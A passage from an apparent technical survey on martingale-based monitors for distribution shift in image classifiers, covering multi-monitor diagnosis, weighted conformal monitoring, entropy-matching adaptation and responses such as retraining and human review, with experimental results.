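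*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), by Schirmer and colleagues, applies the same subtraction to classifiers that update themselves. It flags an image when the classifier's own uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which can change as the classifier does. The monitor takes a lower bound on the share of flagged images and subtracts an upper bound on the share of reference images with high uncertainty but low loss. The lower bound comes from the method that Podkopaev and Ramdas use for drifting risks. That method bounds the average of each image's expected value given the past, so it remains valid when past images have changed the classifier. The entropy bets generally lose their guarantee in that case.

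The assumption about wrong flags is needed here too, and adaptation makes it less likely to hold. A classifier that has learned to be confident about everything produces few flags, whether or not its predictions are right, unless the threshold falls along with its uncertainty. The labelled reference set also has to be fairly large. By the paper's formula, 1,000 labelled images at a level of 0.025 leave a margin of 6 percentage points on the old risk, so smaller increases can go undetected.

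### Reading the cause from the first alarm

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs several monitors at once, each on a different part of the system. Each monitor uses recency prediction, in which a network predicts which of two examples is newer. A monitor raises an alarm when its capital reaches 100, and the first one to do so indicates the cause.

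In Luo and colleagues' flight simulator, one monitor received the camera images and another received the aircraft's deviations from the runway centreline. Noise from a failing camera should mainly change the images, while a new airport should also change the aircraft's path. A third monitor used features from the ResNet-50 layer that responded most to brightness. The table gives the mean number of steps before each monitor's alarm, where each step is one run along the runway.

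| Change | Image monitor | Path monitor | Brightness monitor | Intended monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 15.5 | 26.2 | no alarm | 100% |
| New airport | 22.7 | 16.4 | no alarm | 100% |
| Brightness | 23.0 | 28.8 | 17.7 | 89% |

The image and path monitors both eventually raised an alarm after every kind of change, so the diagnosis depends entirely on which monitor raised its alarm first. The gaps between the two alarms were only 5 to 11 steps. In 11% of the brightness trials, the image monitor raised its alarm first and the diagnosis was wrong.

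A separate comparison of recency prediction and conformal test martingales used 100 trials for each kind of change. Recency prediction detected camera noise in 14.9 steps and a new airport in 21.7, while conformal test martingales took 38.1 and 62.8. Neither method raised a false alarm within 200 steps. On a floating robot in a laboratory, recency prediction detected noise in 23.5 steps and a changed starting position in 18.2, while the conformal monitor took 31.9 and 58.3.

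These accuracy figures come from changes that Hindy and colleagues chose in advance and introduced one at a time. Ville's inequality limits each monitor's probability of a false alarm to 1%, so the probability that any of the three raises one is at most 3%, but it doesn't limit the probability of a wrong diagnosis. A cause with no monitor of its own still gets the label of whichever monitor reacts first. Someone who runs an image classifier could use the same approach with separate monitors for entropy, brightness and sharpness, but would first have to measure the order of alarms on that classifier.

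### Absorbing mild shifts with weighted ranks

*WATCH*, a system by Prinster, Han and colleagues, can diagnose shifts and ignore mild ones. Its main monitor ranks a label-based score, such as the size of the prediction error, so it needs true labels in deployment. A second monitor uses only the inputs and bets on the distance from each new input to its nearest neighbour.

The main monitor starts as an ordinary conformal test martingale. When the second monitor's capital passes a set threshold, the main one stops adding new observations to its pool and starts weighting the pool instead. Each member's weight is an estimate of how much more common inputs like it have become. If night pictures make up 10% of the pool but 50% of the stream, each night picture gets a weight of 5 and each day picture about 0.56. The rank value becomes

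u = (total weight of scores below + V × total weight of equal scores) / (total weight),

where the totals include the new image and V is the usual random tie-breaker. A small network that learns to tell reference inputs from recent ones supplies the weights.

If the weights are right and the relation between images and labels hasn't changed, these ranks are independent and uniform, so the usual false-alarm bound holds. The paper's general theorem requires that a new observation not depend on the order of the earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves. The first four versions of the paper omitted this assumption. The fifth adds it and gives a three-observation counterexample to the old statement. The assumption holds automatically in the setting the experiments use.

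Reweighting can't absorb a shift to images unlike anything in the pool, because there is nothing to give more weight to. The two monitors together therefore suggest a cause:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| high capital | no alarm | mild input shift, absorbed by the weights |
| high capital | alarm | severe input shift |
| low capital | alarm | changed relation between inputs and labels |

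The last row relies on the input monitor raising no alarm, which is risky with images. If that monitor misses JPEG compression, as Luo and colleagues' raw-image monitor did, a compression problem that lowered accuracy would look like a change in the labels.

Prinster and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-32 and brightness corruption, averaging over five runs. On clean images, neither the weighted nor the ordinary monitor raised an alarm. At severity 1, with more than half of the images clean, the ordinary monitor quickly raised an alarm, while the weighted one raised none. At severity 3, with 40% clean images, the weighted monitor's capital rose but stayed below the threshold. At severity 5, with 30% clean images, the weighted monitor raised an alarm. The share of corrupted images rose with the severity, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused that alarm.

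A mild shift in this sense can still lower accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of day pictures and 70% of night pictures correctly. If the share of night pictures rises from 10% to 50%, its accuracy falls from 88% to 80%. With correct weights, the ranks stay uniform, so the main monitor's false-alarm bound still holds and an alarm is unlikely. A test for a 5-point rise in the error rate should eventually raise an alarm. Prinster and colleagues are mainly concerned with prediction sets, which can stay reliable here by growing larger. The risk test is a better guide for a classifier that must give a single label.

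But the risk test is slower. On three tabular datasets in which the relation between inputs and labels changed, the rank-based monitors took between 115 and 192 observations on average to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with a tolerance of zero and the same false-alarm level of 0.01, took between 475 and 813. It uses only whether each prediction set contained the true label, while a rank also reflects how large the error was. The test must allow for uncertainty about the old risk as well.

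### Using the bets to correct the classifier

Bar and colleagues designed their entropy monitor mainly to guide repairs to the classifier. Their method, POEM (protected online entropy matching), uses each bet to work out what the entropy of an image would have been without the shift, then adjusts the network to bring the entropy closer to that value.

The betting factor is also a probability density, so the current stake implies an estimate of the shifted distribution of u. Its distribution function is the integral of the betting factor from 0 to u:

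Q(u) = u − (λ/2) × u(1 − u).

The corrected entropy is the reference entropy at rank Q(u). In the earlier set of ten reference images, an entropy of 0.78 has rank 0.9. With λ = 1, Q(0.9) is 0.855, so the corrected entropy is about 0.68. The method takes a small step to reduce half the squared difference between 0.78 and 0.68, treating 0.68 as fixed.

If nothing has shifted, the stake stays near zero and Q(u) stays close to u, so the correction changes almost nothing. If the classifier has become too confident, the stake is negative and the correction raises the entropy. Methods that always minimise entropy don't stop when there is nothing to correct. In a toy problem with two classes, entropy minimisation produced a classifier that assigned every point to the same class, even without a shift. By a result from optimal transport theory, if the bet exactly matched the true density after the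 shift, the correction would restore the reference distribution while changing the entropies as little as possible overall.

The method updates only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. It waits for 100 images so that the bets are based on some evidence, then updates after every image. It skips images with an entropy above 2.76, because predictions on them are often wrong, and gives more weight to confident predictions.

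The table shows average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5. It includes EATA, the best of the four entropy-minimisation methods compared.

| Classifier | No adaptation | EATA | Entropy matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 31.44% | 38.63% | 38.90% |
| ViT | 51.65% | 64.14% | 67.36% |

Entropy matching improved the ViT on all 15 corruptions, and its accuracy on low-contrast images doubled from 31.93% to 63.99%. For the ResNet50, the lead over EATA is negligible, and the average hides large differences. Accuracy on pixelated images rose from 29.24% to 55.85%, but four corruptions got worse:

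| Corruption | ResNet50 before | ResNet50 after |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 40.30% | 21.59% |
| Elastic transformation | 18.55% | 9.06% |
| Frost | 47.00% | 42.72% |
| Defocus blur | 19.82% | 18.86% |

Snow is the most worrying case, because adaptation removed almost half of the network's remaining accuracy. Accuracy on glass blur nearly doubled from 11.44%, so a low starting point doesn't explain the drop on snow. EATA raised accuracy on snow to 45.11%, so the damage was avoidable. On fog, entropy matching gained less than two points on average, with a standard error of 7.5 points over ten runs, so the outcome depended heavily on which images arrived and in what order.

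Matching the entropies also keeps the monitor from detecting the shift, so the capital can stop growing while the classifier still misclassifies four out of five snowy images.

Much of the improvement also comes from parts of the method other than the betting. With the plain matching loss, without skipping or weighting, the ResNet50 reached only 32.49% and the ViT 60.64%, so the bets alone account for about one point of the ResNet50's gain and nine of the ViT's nearly sixteen. Some of the remaining gain may come from larger updates, because the weights range from 1 to about 250 for the most confident predictions.

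Entropy matching did almost nothing on clean images, as intended. The ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 79.95%, and the ViT's went from 84.52% to 84.48%. The four other methods barely changed accuracy either, but they altered the networks more. The sum of squared changes to the ResNet50's parameters was 0.17 with entropy matching and between 5.9 and 29 with the others. Two of the others also roughly tripled the ResNet50's calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, while entropy matching left it unchanged.

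Bar and colleagues also switched the corruption repeatedly during a single stream. The ViT improved even when each corruption lasted only 100 images. The ResNet50 needed longer, and with 2,000 images per corruption it gained 4.64 points over no adaptation.

### Repair, retraining and human review

Adaptation of this kind needs no labels and starts within minutes on a busy camera, but it responds to every cause in the same way. Hindy and colleagues measured how much the right response matters, using the average squared error of the aircraft's position and heading estimates, which was 0.17 before any change. The right response was to replace the camera for camera noise and to retrain with extra weight on recent images for a new airport, while the wrong response swapped the two.

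| Change | No response | Equal-weight retraining | Wrong response | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

Retraining on noisy images halves the error, but replacing the camera almost eliminates the damage. At a new airport, replacing the camera has almost no effect.

They also compared targeted responses with a maintenance schedule that carried out every intervention at fixed intervals. When changes came every 100 steps on average, there were no crashes with the monitors, but maintenance every 100 steps led to 5.6 crashes per 1,000 steps. Maintenance every 50 steps gave a lower average error than the monitors did (0.248 against 0.281) but still led to 3.8 crashes per 1,000 steps, because the aircraft could crash within 45 steps of a change.

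Retraining is slow and needs labels for the new images, so a false alarm wastes time and labelling work. Vovk and colleagues reduce that risk by training three models, each on two thirds of the training data, and running a test martingale on each. They retrain when two of the three capitals have reached 100. On unshifted data, the expected number of capitals that ever reach 100 is at most 0.03, so the probability that two do is at most 1.5%. They also propose, but did not test, choosing the retraining data by running a martingale backwards from the most recent observation until it detects a change, then using only the data after that point.

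Human review is the easiest way to find out whether an alarm matters. After an entropy alarm, a person can label a random sample of new images. With 300 labels, an error rate of around 30% can be estimated to within about 5 percentage points. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one check, because the reviewer fixes the sample size beforehand and looks once. If the error rate is acceptable, the operator can make the new images the reference set and restart the monitor with a smaller α. Otherwise, the same 300 images will often show the cause, since a person can recognise snow or a dirty lens at a glance. At the hospital with 40 scans a day, collecting the sample takes just over a week, so staff may want to double-check the classifier's diagnoses in the meantime.
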